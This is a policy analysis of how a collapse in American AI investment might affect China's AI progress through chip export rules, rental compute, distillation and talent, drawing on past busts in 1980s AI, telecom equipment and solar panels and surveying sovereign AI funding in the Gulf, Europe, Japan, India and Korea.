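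China also has new data centres that lack chips. Goldman Sachs found in July that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Rhodium Group notes that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named compute as a core constraint.

The combined capital expenditure of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu is on course to reach about $100 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 total, so these companies can clearly still find things to buy. Some of the money goes on buildings and more expensive components, and some on Chinese chips, which cost two to four times as much as imported ones for the same amount of compute.

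A shortage of foreign chips therefore makes money more important for companies that can switch to Chinese ones. A developer that needed $1 billion for imported chips might need $2 billion to $4 billion for equivalent Chinese chips, if it could find enough of them. Beddor's claim fits ByteDance and Tencent well, at least for now, but is less true of a start-up with heavy losses, because a funding freeze could stop it from buying even the chips that are available.

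### Who would get the idle chips

The new rule has already left some data centres with chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent. Data centre owners across Asia are trying to rent the spare capacity to American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The November price was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

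If American AI investment collapsed, rents would probably fall much further. If they halved, a developer could rent twice as much compute for the same money. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so that doubling would equal about five months of growth.

Most Chinese developers could not legally use the extra chips for a large training run. The US rule covers installed chips as well as new shipments. An owner must get permission before it starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A glut would therefore lower the price of compute without giving China much more of it, unless Washington granted licences or failed to enforce the rule.

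Chinese companies still have several ways around the rule. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could help ByteDance if officials interpret the exemption generously. Chinese companies can also still rent clusters below the threshold. These would be useful for experiments or serving customers, but 750 H100s is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

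A crash would also give struggling data centres a stronger reason to break the rules. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of Nvidia B200s bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. An owner that lost its American customers might vet new ones less carefully. If bankrupt companies sold their chips, smugglers would probably find more for sale, at lower prices.

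An August 2026 opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, written by a doctoral student in international studies, argues that a crash could make chips harder for China to get. The writer expects state finance to protect China from the financial shock but sees the supply of compute as its weak point. If a crash left only a few large, cautious hardware companies, the US government could find it easier to control what they sold.

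The article offers no data for its argument, but the rental market provides a good case for it. Smaller companies and intermediaries have been important to China's access to chips. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is now under US criminal investigation. Such companies would be among the first to fail in a credit freeze, and larger owners have more to lose by breaking the rules.

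The argument is weaker for chip making, where a few companies already dominate. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments of some chips to ByteDance and Baidu because of the new rule, even though no crash has made them more cautious. After a crash, desperate sellers could make chips easier to get for the first year or so, but access could then tighten as the weakest of them closed.

### Engineers and customers

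American developers that ran out of money would lay off researchers, and some might move to China. According to Recorded Future (2025), the international pool of AI talent still favours the United States, but the country's advantage in attracting immigrants is declining. There is little evidence on how many researchers would leave. Google, Meta and other companies that could still pay them would also want to hire them.

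The benefit to China would probably be modest unless a few of the researchers knew something especially valuable. Under the estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, 10% more researchers would raise research input by about 7% if compute stayed the same. The gain might be smaller in China, where compute is scarcer.

Chinese developers are already gaining customers because their models are cheap. The American coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese open-weight model, and Rhodium Group finds that American businesses are moving simpler tasks to such models to save money. This shift would probably speed up if American developers raised prices to survive.

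But serving more customers takes more compute. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in 2026 while it added servers. If foreign companies ran open-weight models on their own computers, they would not use up Chinese chips, but they would pay the developers little or nothing. New customers would therefore help China's position in the world market more than its frontier research.

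### How China could slow down and still catch up

A country that is behind makes progress in two ways: through its own work and by copying the leader. A simple equation is

Chinese progress per year = o + k × g

where o is progress from China's own work, g is the gap with the United States, and k is the rate at which Chinese developers close the gap by copying. Suppose the gap is 8 index points, o is 6 and k is 1. Chinese progress is then 6 + 8 = 14 points a year, the same as American progress, and the gap stays constant. The values of o and k are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them well.

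If American progress halves to 7 points a year, Chinese developers can still copy American work from before the collapse. They progress faster than the Americans for a while, but have less to copy as the gap shrinks. The table shows the results after one year.

| Case | American progress | Chinese progress | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 14 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| American progress halves | 7 | 11.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
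| American progress and China's own work both halve | 7 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9 |

In both collapse cases, China's progress slows but its gap with the United States in points narrows. In the last case, the gap in months grows because American models take longer to gain each point, so an official could conclude that China was catching up or falling behind depending on which measure they used. China would take about ten months, instead of seven, to reach the level American models had when the collapse began.

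Copying could also become harder, for example if American companies blocked distillation. If k fell to 0.5 when American progress halved, Chinese progress in the first year would be about 9.4 points, even if China's own work continued as before.

The table below brings the possible effects together. The delays are rough estimates of how long each would take to affect Chinese progress.

| Channel | Effect on Chinese progress | Likely delay | Strength of evidence |
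|---|---|---|---|
| Less distillation from American models | Slower | A few months if companies block access, longer if they only stop improving their models | Moderate, but much of it comes from American developers and unnamed sources |
| Fewer American breakthroughs to copy | Slower | Gradual over 4 to 8 months, then growing | Good that copying happens, weak on how much it adds |
| Cheaper rented compute | Slightly faster while the rules hold, much faster if they fail | Weeks to months | Moderate on prices, weak on enforcement |
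| More smuggled chips | Faster | Several months | Good on past smuggling, weak on a crash |
| Available engineers | Slightly faster | Six months to two years | Weak |
| New customers | Slightly faster, if developers have chips to serve them | Several months | Moderate on demand, weak on research |
| Fewer, larger hardware companies | Slower | One to several years | Weak |

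## What governments and rivals did in earlier investment busts

Investors withdrew from AI in the late 1980s, telecommunications equipment after 2000 and solar panels between 2008 and 2013, all technologies that governments were competing to lead. Some governments kept funding them, while others cut their spending at about the same time as investors did. Chinese companies eventually took the lead in telecommunications equipment and solar panels, but mainly by making established products more cheaply.

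### AI in the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge by running many processors at once. Japan invited Britain to take part, but after a British delegation visited in October 1981, Britain set up its own programme, Alvey, instead. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The European Community started ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to do research together.

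| Programme | Dates | Budget | After 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About $400m, public | Ran to its planned end, followed by a small extension |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | About $1bn, public | Cut AI and moved money into parallel computers |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988, with some projects running to 1990 | £350m, of which about £200m public | Ended without a successor of similar size |
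| ESPRIT (European Community) | From 1984 | 1.5bn ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for the first phase, half of it public | Budget roughly doubled for the second phase |

DARPA officials used fear of Japan to win funding from Congress, although they did not share that fear. *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme (Roland and Shiman 2002), describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and his colleagues visited Japan to assess the threat and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. One senior congressional aide urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

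Competition with Japan did not protect the budget of DARPA's Strategic Computing program for long. DARPA planned to spend $95 million on the program in 1985 and $150 million in each later year, but annual spending never reached $150 million, according to Roland and Shiman's figures.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95m | $68.2m | 28% |
| 1986 | $150m | $104m | 31% |
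| 1987 | $150m | $102.3m | 32% |
| 1988 | $150m | $132m | 12% |
| 1990 | $150m | Under $100m | More than 33% |

Part of the early shortfall was only a transfer, because DARPA moved some chip research to the missile-defence programme. Most of the 1986 cut came from Congress's worry about the budget deficit and had nothing to do with AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic spending cuts. He exempted military pay and missile defence, so the Pentagon's other programmes lost more.

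AI companies got into serious trouble a year or two later. Many sold expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) or LISP machines (computers built to run LISP, the main AI programming language of the time). The market for LISP machines collapsed as ordinary workstations became more powerful. Software start-ups also failed to produce products as quickly as their venture investors expected.

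The government then cut its AI funding as well. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought existing AI methods would not work on larger problems and that more money would not produce the new ideas the field needed. Under him, the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third.

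DARPA had hired two California start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system that other developers could adapt to their own problems. Schwartz let their contracts run to the end but made clear that they could expect no more money for this work. Both firms survived by going back to consulting and custom software, but most of the other start-ups founded in the same period disappeared.

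Despite his cuts elsewhere, Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress. He also appears to have supported a battle-planning system that the army wanted, and he promoted parallel computers, which he considered a better investment than AI. By September 1988, DARPA had awarded $55.7 million in contracts for a second generation of these machines. Its computing research later grew under a new name, High Performance Computing.

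DARPA's cuts coincided with the private bust partly because officials and investors had seen the same disappointing results. Chinese officials might likewise lose interest in AI if investment collapsed because AI systems had stopped improving or failed to earn money. They would have less reason to lose interest if the cause were high interest rates or a panic among American lenders.

Some people involved in the American programme blamed the budget cuts for its limited results. Because of the cuts, Carnegie Mellon University got one self-driving vehicle instead of five, and some projects never received the parallel computers they expected. But Roland and Shiman conclude that nobody at the time knew enough to build a general-purpose expert system. More money might therefore have produced better computers and speech recognition, but not the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

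### Why Britain stopped and others continued

Britain's programme was vulnerable because it relied on companies to pay their share. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, industry was to do £300 million of research and universities £50 million. The committee that designed the programme wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused, saying that companies paying only 10% would not be committed enough (Hansard, 1984). They limited public money to half the cost of any industrial work.

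Under that rule, the government would pay £150 million towards industrial research and £50 million for universities, for the total of £200 million. If companies had halved their contribution from £150 million to £75 million, the government could have paid only £75 million to match it, and the whole programme would have shrunk from £350 million to £200 million. Guangzhou's AI fund also caps the public share, so a fall in private investment would likewise limit how much public money it could receive.

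A committee of officials, academics and industrialists wanted Britain to extend the Alvey computer project on a larger scale, with $800 million for research and $700 million for applications over five years, according to Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. In October 1987 a minister told Parliament that a wider review of research priorities had delayed the announcement of a successor, as Hansard's *alvey programme* records. The government never funded a programme of the size the committee wanted, and Britain came to rely more on ESPRIT.

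The decision also reflected the government's politics. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, treats the programme as a puzzle because a government that wanted the state to withdraw from markets was putting money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. A government with those views had little reason to spend more when the first five years ended. China's leaders would start from the opposite position, because they see directing investment as a normal part of their job.

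Neither Japan nor the European Community slowed down in response to American cuts in AI spending. Japan's Fifth Generation project continued after the country's share prices crashed in 1990, although by then it had only about two years left. The Community's ESPRIT programme grew, but it covered chips, software, office systems and factory automation as well as AI, so it was less exposed to disappointment with any one of them. Both programmes had multi-year budgets. China's funds often have long lives too, which would make a sudden stop less likely.

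Japan continued its project but did not overtake the United States. The project trained researchers and produced working parallel computers, but the computers were not a commercial success, partly because ordinary computers improved so quickly. American companies still led in processors and software in the 1990s. The United States could cut its public AI programme and keep its lead because its much larger computer industry kept investing. An IBM executive told Schwartz that IBM had to spend $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. DARPA planned to spend that much on its whole programme over ten years.

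### Telecommunications after 2000

The telecommunications bust is a closer match for a collapse in private finance. In the late 1990s, new American phone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks, expecting traffic to grow much faster than it did. Equipment makers lent some of these companies the money to buy their products. Lucent, then the largest American equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000. When the borrowers failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the money it had lent. Wang and Chen see the same danger in today's circular AI deals.

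Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $8.5 billion in 2003, partly because it had spun off two large businesses. Revenue at Nortel, its Canadian competitor, fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to about $10 billion in 2003. Both companies laid off most of their workers. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009 after an accounting scandal and another recession.

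The American government did not rescue the equipment makers, and not every foreign competitor benefited. Ericsson of Sweden cut its staff by about half and had to raise 30 billion kronor (about $3 billion) from its shareholders in 2002. It survived because shareholders put in the money and because its main business, mobile networks, recovered sooner than the fibre-optic networks that Nortel depended on.

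Huawei, the leading Chinese equipment maker, also slowed when the market crashed, but only for about a year. It sold its power-supply business to the American company Emerson for $750 million in 2001, which gave it cash for the downturn, and its sales fell in 2002. It then grew quickly by offering cheaper equipment, first in poorer countries and later in Europe. In 2012 it overtook Ericsson to become the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment by revenue.

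Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese state contributed to this growth. The state-owned China Development Bank agreed to a $10 billion credit line for Huawei and its customers in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. These figures are borrowing limits, so they overstate the amount lent. Most of the credit was for foreign phone companies buying Huawei's equipment. These loans helped Huawei win orders but did not pay directly for its research.

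The largest well-known estimate comes from The Wall Street Journal, which in 2019 put state support for Huawei at up to $75 billion. About $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, about $25 billion was tax savings, and only $1.6 billion was grants. Huawei rejected the estimate and said it had received small research grants like those available to other companies. A loan that the borrower repays is worth much less to it than a grant of the same size, so adding the two overstates the subsidy.

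Huawei also had advantages that did not depend on state banks. Its engineers cost far less than those in the United States or Canada, its home market was growing, and it spent at least a tenth of its revenue on research in most years. Lucent and Nortel had made serious mistakes before Huawei was a major competitor outside China. State credit probably sped up Huawei's expansion abroad, but it explains little of the American and Canadian collapse.

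### Solar panels from 2008 to 2013

State lending had a clearer effect on solar panels. Manufacturers had expanded to supply European countries, especially Germany and Spain, that paid generous prices for solar power. Spain cut its support in 2008, and the financial crisis made new solar farms harder to finance. Chinese manufacturers kept building factories anyway. The price of solar panels fell by about 80% between 2008 and 2013, from around $4 per watt of capacity to less than $1.

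Many Western solar manufacturers could not survive at such low prices. Three American companies, Evergreen Solar, SpectraWatt and Solyndra, filed for bankruptcy in August and September 2011. The federal government had guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, and taxpayers lost most of that money. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in April 2012, and a South Korean company bought it. The United States put tariffs on Chinese panels the same year, too late to save these firms.

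Chinese manufacturers had better access to credit. In 2010 the China Development Bank offered the largest of them credit lines worth more than $30 billion in total, although they seem to have borrowed only a small part of it. The offers still helped, because other lenders could assume the state would not let a big manufacturer fail. Local governments offered cheap land and tax breaks to attract factories, and unprofitable factories stayed open to protect jobs.

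China eventually let some of these companies fail. Suntech, once the world's largest solar panel maker, missed a $541 million bond payment in March 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered bankruptcy that month. The subsidiary's creditors, including banks, recovered roughly a third of what they were owed, but another Chinese company bought the subsidiary and its factories stayed in China.

Beijing also replaced the foreign customers with domestic ones. In 2013 it set a target of 35 gigawatts of solar power by 2015 and offered fixed payments to people who generated it. By the end of 2013, China was the world's largest market for panels. Its manufacturers already made most of the world's panels, and their share later rose above 80%.

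In this case China kept investing through a collapse in prices and ended up with a much larger share of the industry. But the investment also led to bad loans and years of low profits, and strict lenders would have forced many of the factories to close sooner. Public funding for AI could follow the same pattern, with local governments paying for data centres that private investors would not finance. Whether that would speed up research depends on the equipment in those data centres.

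### Research spending in recessions

Not all companies cut research when business is bad. In theory, a recession can be a good time for research, because staff have fewer orders to fill and the results may arrive when demand has recovered. But a company can do this only if it can pay its researchers in the meantime.

*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) examined how research investment changed as sales rose and fell at about 13,000 French companies between 1994 and 2004. It identified companies with credit problems mainly by whether they had failed to pay their suppliers. When sales were weak, companies without credit problems invested relatively more in research, while those with credit problems invested relatively less.

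The difference appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer lenders as security. The companies with the tightest credit also cut research sharply in recessions and did not raise it as much in good years. For example, a company that cuts research by 20% in a recession and raises it by 10% in the recovery ends up 12% below where it began, even though business has returned to normal.

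Specialist AI developers in both countries fit this description, because they rely on outside money and those that rent their compute have little collateral. But the companies in the study were mostly much smaller than today's AI developers, and France had no crash between 1994 and 2004 as severe as the one in 2008. The study is therefore better evidence about which companies would cut research than about how much they would cut.

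The financial crisis gives a rough idea of how far research spending can fall in a bust. Business spending on research and development across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by about 4.5% in 2009, according to OECD figures. That was a record fall, but small compared with the drop in share prices, which fell by around half in many countries. Established companies did most of this research and had sales to pay for it. Research at companies that depend on new investors could fall much further.

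Governments at first spent more on research. The 2009 US stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, an extra $10.4 billion and the National Science Foundation an extra $3 billion. China's total spending on research and development grew by about a quarter that year, although a broader official survey may account for some of the increase.

Governments cut research funding later, once they worried more about debt than about the recession. Automatic spending cuts took about 5%, or $1.5 billion, from the National Institutes of Health budget in 2013. Spain cut its public research budget by more than a third over roughly four years, while Germany kept raising its own. DARPA's AI programme had faced similar cuts in 1986.

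Public money could therefore protect AI research for a year or two after a collapse, then decline as the shortage of new compute began to matter. The risk would be highest for governments already heavily in debt, which in China describes cities and provinces more than the central government.

### Why frontier AI is different

China's success in solar panels and network equipment is weak evidence that it could take the lead in frontier AI after a collapse in American AI investment. In both industries, Chinese companies could buy what they needed to compete. Solar manufacturers bought production lines from German, Swiss and American suppliers, and Huawei used American chips in its equipment for years. Chinese AI developers cannot freely buy the best chips, and China's own chip makers are still years behind.

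Between 2019 and 2020, the United States cut off most of Huawei's supply of advanced chips. Huawei could still borrow from Chinese banks, but loans could not replace the chips. The company's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, mainly because it could no longer make enough competitive smartphones and had sold its budget phone brand.

Solar panels also changed more slowly than AI models do. A panel sold in 2013 worked in much the same way as one sold in 2008, so a company could win by making more of them at a lower cost. An AI developer that copied today's best model and spent five years making it cheaper would have an obsolete product. To stay at the frontier, it has to pay each year for new research and larger training runs, which may not work.

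AI in the 1980s was closer to today's frontier AI in that respect, because progress depended on research that might fail, but spending was far smaller. The large cloud companies now spend as much every 11 hours as DARPA's programme was meant to spend in a decade, before adjusting for inflation. The low cost was partly why Japan and the European Community could continue without private investors.

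The solar panel industry is a better guide to what might happen to existing AI models. Once a model is good enough for office work or customer service, low prices matter more than being first, and developers can run some such services on weaker Chinese chips. With cheap state credit, Chinese companies could sell these services at a loss until American competitors gave up, while still lacking the compute to train a frontier model.

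## Whether other governments would keep funding AI

Governments outside the United States and China would probably keep funding AI after a collapse in American AI investment, because few of them started funding it to make a profit. They want to protect sensitive data, support local industry and depend less on the two leading countries. But most of their projects build data centres around American chips or adapt foreign companies' models, so these projects would do little on their own to advance frontier AI.

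*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 184 government-backed AI projects up to June 2026. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% develop or adapt models. The money is much more concentrated than the projects. Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are better evidence of what governments intend to spend than of what they have spent.

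In June 2026, the United States gave other governments a new reason to keep funding AI. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper compares this with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny even allies access to GPS in a crisis. A crash in AI shares would not remove the worry about losing access, and might add to it, because customers could also lose a model if its developer ran out of money.

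### Oil money in the Gulf

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Part of that money is in American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's listing in November left MGX with an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). A collapse would shrink that gain and lower the value of MGX's other AI investments at the same time.

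MGX also depends on private investors. It raised nearly $50 billion for a new fund in 2026, relying on outside investors for the first time (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). They came from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). Some of what looks like Gulf state money therefore comes from investors who might withdraw in a crash. In October, MGX's board discussed selling some holdings to pay its investors early, according to the state news agency (WAM, 2026, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026*).

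At home, the UAE has trained its own open-weight models, called Falcon, but most of its large projects use American technology. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi that runs on Oracle's systems and has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so 4,000 chips would cost at most $200 million, about 6% of the cloud's budget. The rest presumably pays for software, services and staff. A large budget for "sovereign AI" may therefore buy little of the compute that frontier research needs.

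Abu Dhabi's latest agreements also lean towards using AI. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November the state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan oil production. EnterpriseAM's *More UAE-France cooperation, M42, Adia, Hotpack lock in overseas* (2026) reports that in October three Abu Dhabi institutions signed preliminary agreements with AMI Labs, a Paris developer founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. AMI trains models on video and the physical world instead of mainly on text. The agreements with AMI give Abu Dhabi a link to a developer outside the United States, but nobody disclosed any sums.

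Saudi Arabia has put more state money into AI since October, though much less than its plans require. On 1 November the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, the national AI company, for about $2.6 billion in cash, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The country's sovereign wealth fund owns the rest. About a week later Humain arranged state loans of up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

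Together, the cash and loans come to about $3.3 billion. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one gigawatt costs almost $40 billion. At that price, the new money would cover less than 3% of the plan's cost.

Humain plans to sign up customers and use their contracts to attract lenders and outside shareholders, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). That would leave it exposed to a fall in demand for compute. One prospective tenant, the neocloud Nebius, may take half of the first 100 megawatts at a proposed site, and Nebius relies heavily on American customers. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the Aramco deal could mean Humain was struggling to attract private money, and that the war with Iran had lengthened the wait for profits.

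A crash that caused a global recession would also reduce oil income. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia cut public spending and tripled its value-added tax. But its wealth fund bought billions of dollars of American and European shares in the same months because they were cheap. The Gulf states could therefore delay data centres at home while buying more shares in foreign AI companies.

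### Public budgets in Europe, Japan and India

The European Union's largest plan depends mainly on private companies. InvestAI, which the European Commission announced in February 2025, aims for €200 billion, with €50 billion from public sources and €150 billion from private ones. If private investors provided only half their share and governments paid everything they had promised, the total would fall to €125 billion.

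The programme is meant to help build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would have 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one American site, Colossus 2. Europe would import the chips, and its factories pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones.

European governments have spent much less so far. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe between 2013 and 2024. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Spending was rising quickly, and 28% of the British total and about 40% of the German total came in 2024. These figures leave out some forms of support, but they are closer to actual spending than the announcements are.

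France relies heavily on foreign money for AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, most of it from private and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE. MGX and Nvidia are among the partners in a large AI campus in France. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, raised €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in 2025. Mistral would be better placed than most European developers to survive an American crash, but it would still need foreign chips.

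A government can drop AI projects quickly. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that its predecessor had announced them without setting aside the money. Ten months later it revived the largest one, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million. American companies pledged £31 billion for AI and other technology in Britain in September 2025, far more than the roughly £2 billion that the government had allocated to its AI plan that June. If those companies cut their spending, the British government could not easily make up the difference.

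Japan is more willing to use public money. Its economy ministry's budget for fiscal 2026 included about 1.23 trillion yen ($7.9 billion) for AI and chips, a figure also listed in Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, an online tracker. Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies and AI developers, and wants enough capability of its own to fall back on if foreign suppliers fail. But it also has a large private stake in the American boom through SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders.

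India has the most projects in CNAS's index, with 11, but a much smaller budget. In 2024 it approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years for its national AI programme. It budgeted 20 billion rupees for 2025–26, then lowered the estimate to 8 billion during the year. The programme supports models for Indian languages and the use of those models in health and education. India is not trying to match the newest American models, so it could continue most of this work with existing ones.

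Other countries also tend to adapt existing models instead of training their own. Of 25 national projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. If Meta stopped releasing new versions, these projects would keep their copies but would need another source of improvements, which China could provide. Projects in five countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the UAE, already use Alibaba's Qwen models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). A collapse in American AI investment could therefore leave more governments dependent on Chinese developers, even if Chinese research also slowed.

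About 40% of national model projects train a model from scratch, often because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. They can still be useful. A Swiss canton adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models.

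### Chip exporters

A cut in American AI spending would hurt Taiwan and South Korea more directly because they make the chips. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker, got about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers in 2025. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports that year. The country's two largest memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, supply high-bandwidth memory for AI chips.

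South Korea's last chip slump shows how a collapse in AI investment could affect public research. Its chip exports fell by about 24% in 2023, and lower company profits were one reason tax revenue fell far short of the government's forecast. The government then cut its research budget for 2024 by about 15%. It said it was cutting waste, so the slump was probably only part of the cause. It increased the budget again in 2025. If chip exports fell by 24% from their 2025 level, the country's total exports would fall by about 6%.

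South Korea has since made AI a much higher priority. It budgeted about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025. It also planned a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips and other industries over five years, with about half the money coming from private sources. A downturn in the chip industry would hurt both the public and private funding, because companies such as Samsung pay taxes and are also natural investors in the fund.

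South Korea has more of the necessary industries than most countries. It makes memory and processors, and has start-ups that design AI chips and several companies that train language models. A consortium led by SK Telecom released A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, under a government programme. SK Telecom trained it from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips that it bought itself. OpenAI was using the equivalent of at least 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so the Korean cluster had less than a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power.

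Taiwan is less able to turn its factories into a national AI programme. TSMC makes chips to designs that belong to Nvidia and other customers, so it could not simply keep the unsold ones. But CNAS lists Taiwan, with South Korea, India and Britain, among the few places that have working projects in compute, models and data. In a crash, Taiwan and South Korea might both protect their chip makers before spending more on models, since chip makers employ more people and earn far more abroad than model developers do.

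### Whether authoritarian governments would keep advanced AI alive

Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?*, written in the first half of 2025, argues that a crash would not end the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. American companies would look for other ways to pay for it, and could sell more ordinary products, seek support from Washington or turn to authoritarian governments. Its main example is OpenAI's relationship with the Gulf monarchies, which have large wealth funds and want to become technology centres.

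Gulf funds have rescued American companies before. In November 2007, as the financial crisis developed, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority agreed to invest $7.5 billion in Citigroup. Citigroup's shares then lost most of their value, and the fund tried and failed to recover its losses. This precedent makes another rescue plausible, but the losses give Abu Dhabi a reason to demand better terms or wait for prices to fall further.

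The Gulf states could probably save one or two developers but would find it much harder to replace the investment lost across the industry. MGX's $49 billion fund would pay for about 15 months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate. If the large cloud companies halved their capital expenditure, the same fund would fill the gap for only six weeks. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia could spend more, since their wealth funds hold well over $2 trillion in total. But much of that is in property, companies and domestic projects that they could not sell quickly without taking a loss.

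Computer Weekly's argument is about who would pay American companies, and it is weaker as a prediction that authoritarian governments would build frontier AI themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier AI. The Gulf states have money and energy but lack enough experienced researchers and developers. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Gulf states' recent agreements as combining Gulf funding with American technology and expertise. The United States can also refuse to license chip exports to them. Russia has large military ambitions for AI but spends little on it by world standards.

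Even rich governments might underestimate the cost of developing a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. OpenAI's total research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as the final training runs of its released models. If the projections cover only final training runs and that ratio still holds, the research behind one new model could cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Building an older model is much cheaper. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026.

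China is the exception among authoritarian states because it already has its own developers, researchers and chip makers. A crash could make the others somewhat more capable by letting them hire unemployed researchers and buy chips at lower prices. The UAE would be best placed to benefit, since it already trains models and owns data centres. It would still need the US government's permission to buy American chips, so the US would keep some control over its programme.

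### Defence money and a wider spread of AI

Military spending could sustain AI development in countries that cannot afford frontier models. Bego (2026) argues in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that this money could help more countries build competitive AI industries. "Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses.

Armed forces can be reliable first customers for young companies. Their contracts help these companies grow and attract investors and engineers. Engineers who later move to civilian companies take their knowledge with them. Bego points out that Silicon Valley grew partly through Cold War defence contracts. South Korea and Israel have built strong technology industries alongside their armed forces, and Ukraine has developed drones and AI systems that it can test in combat and sell abroad.

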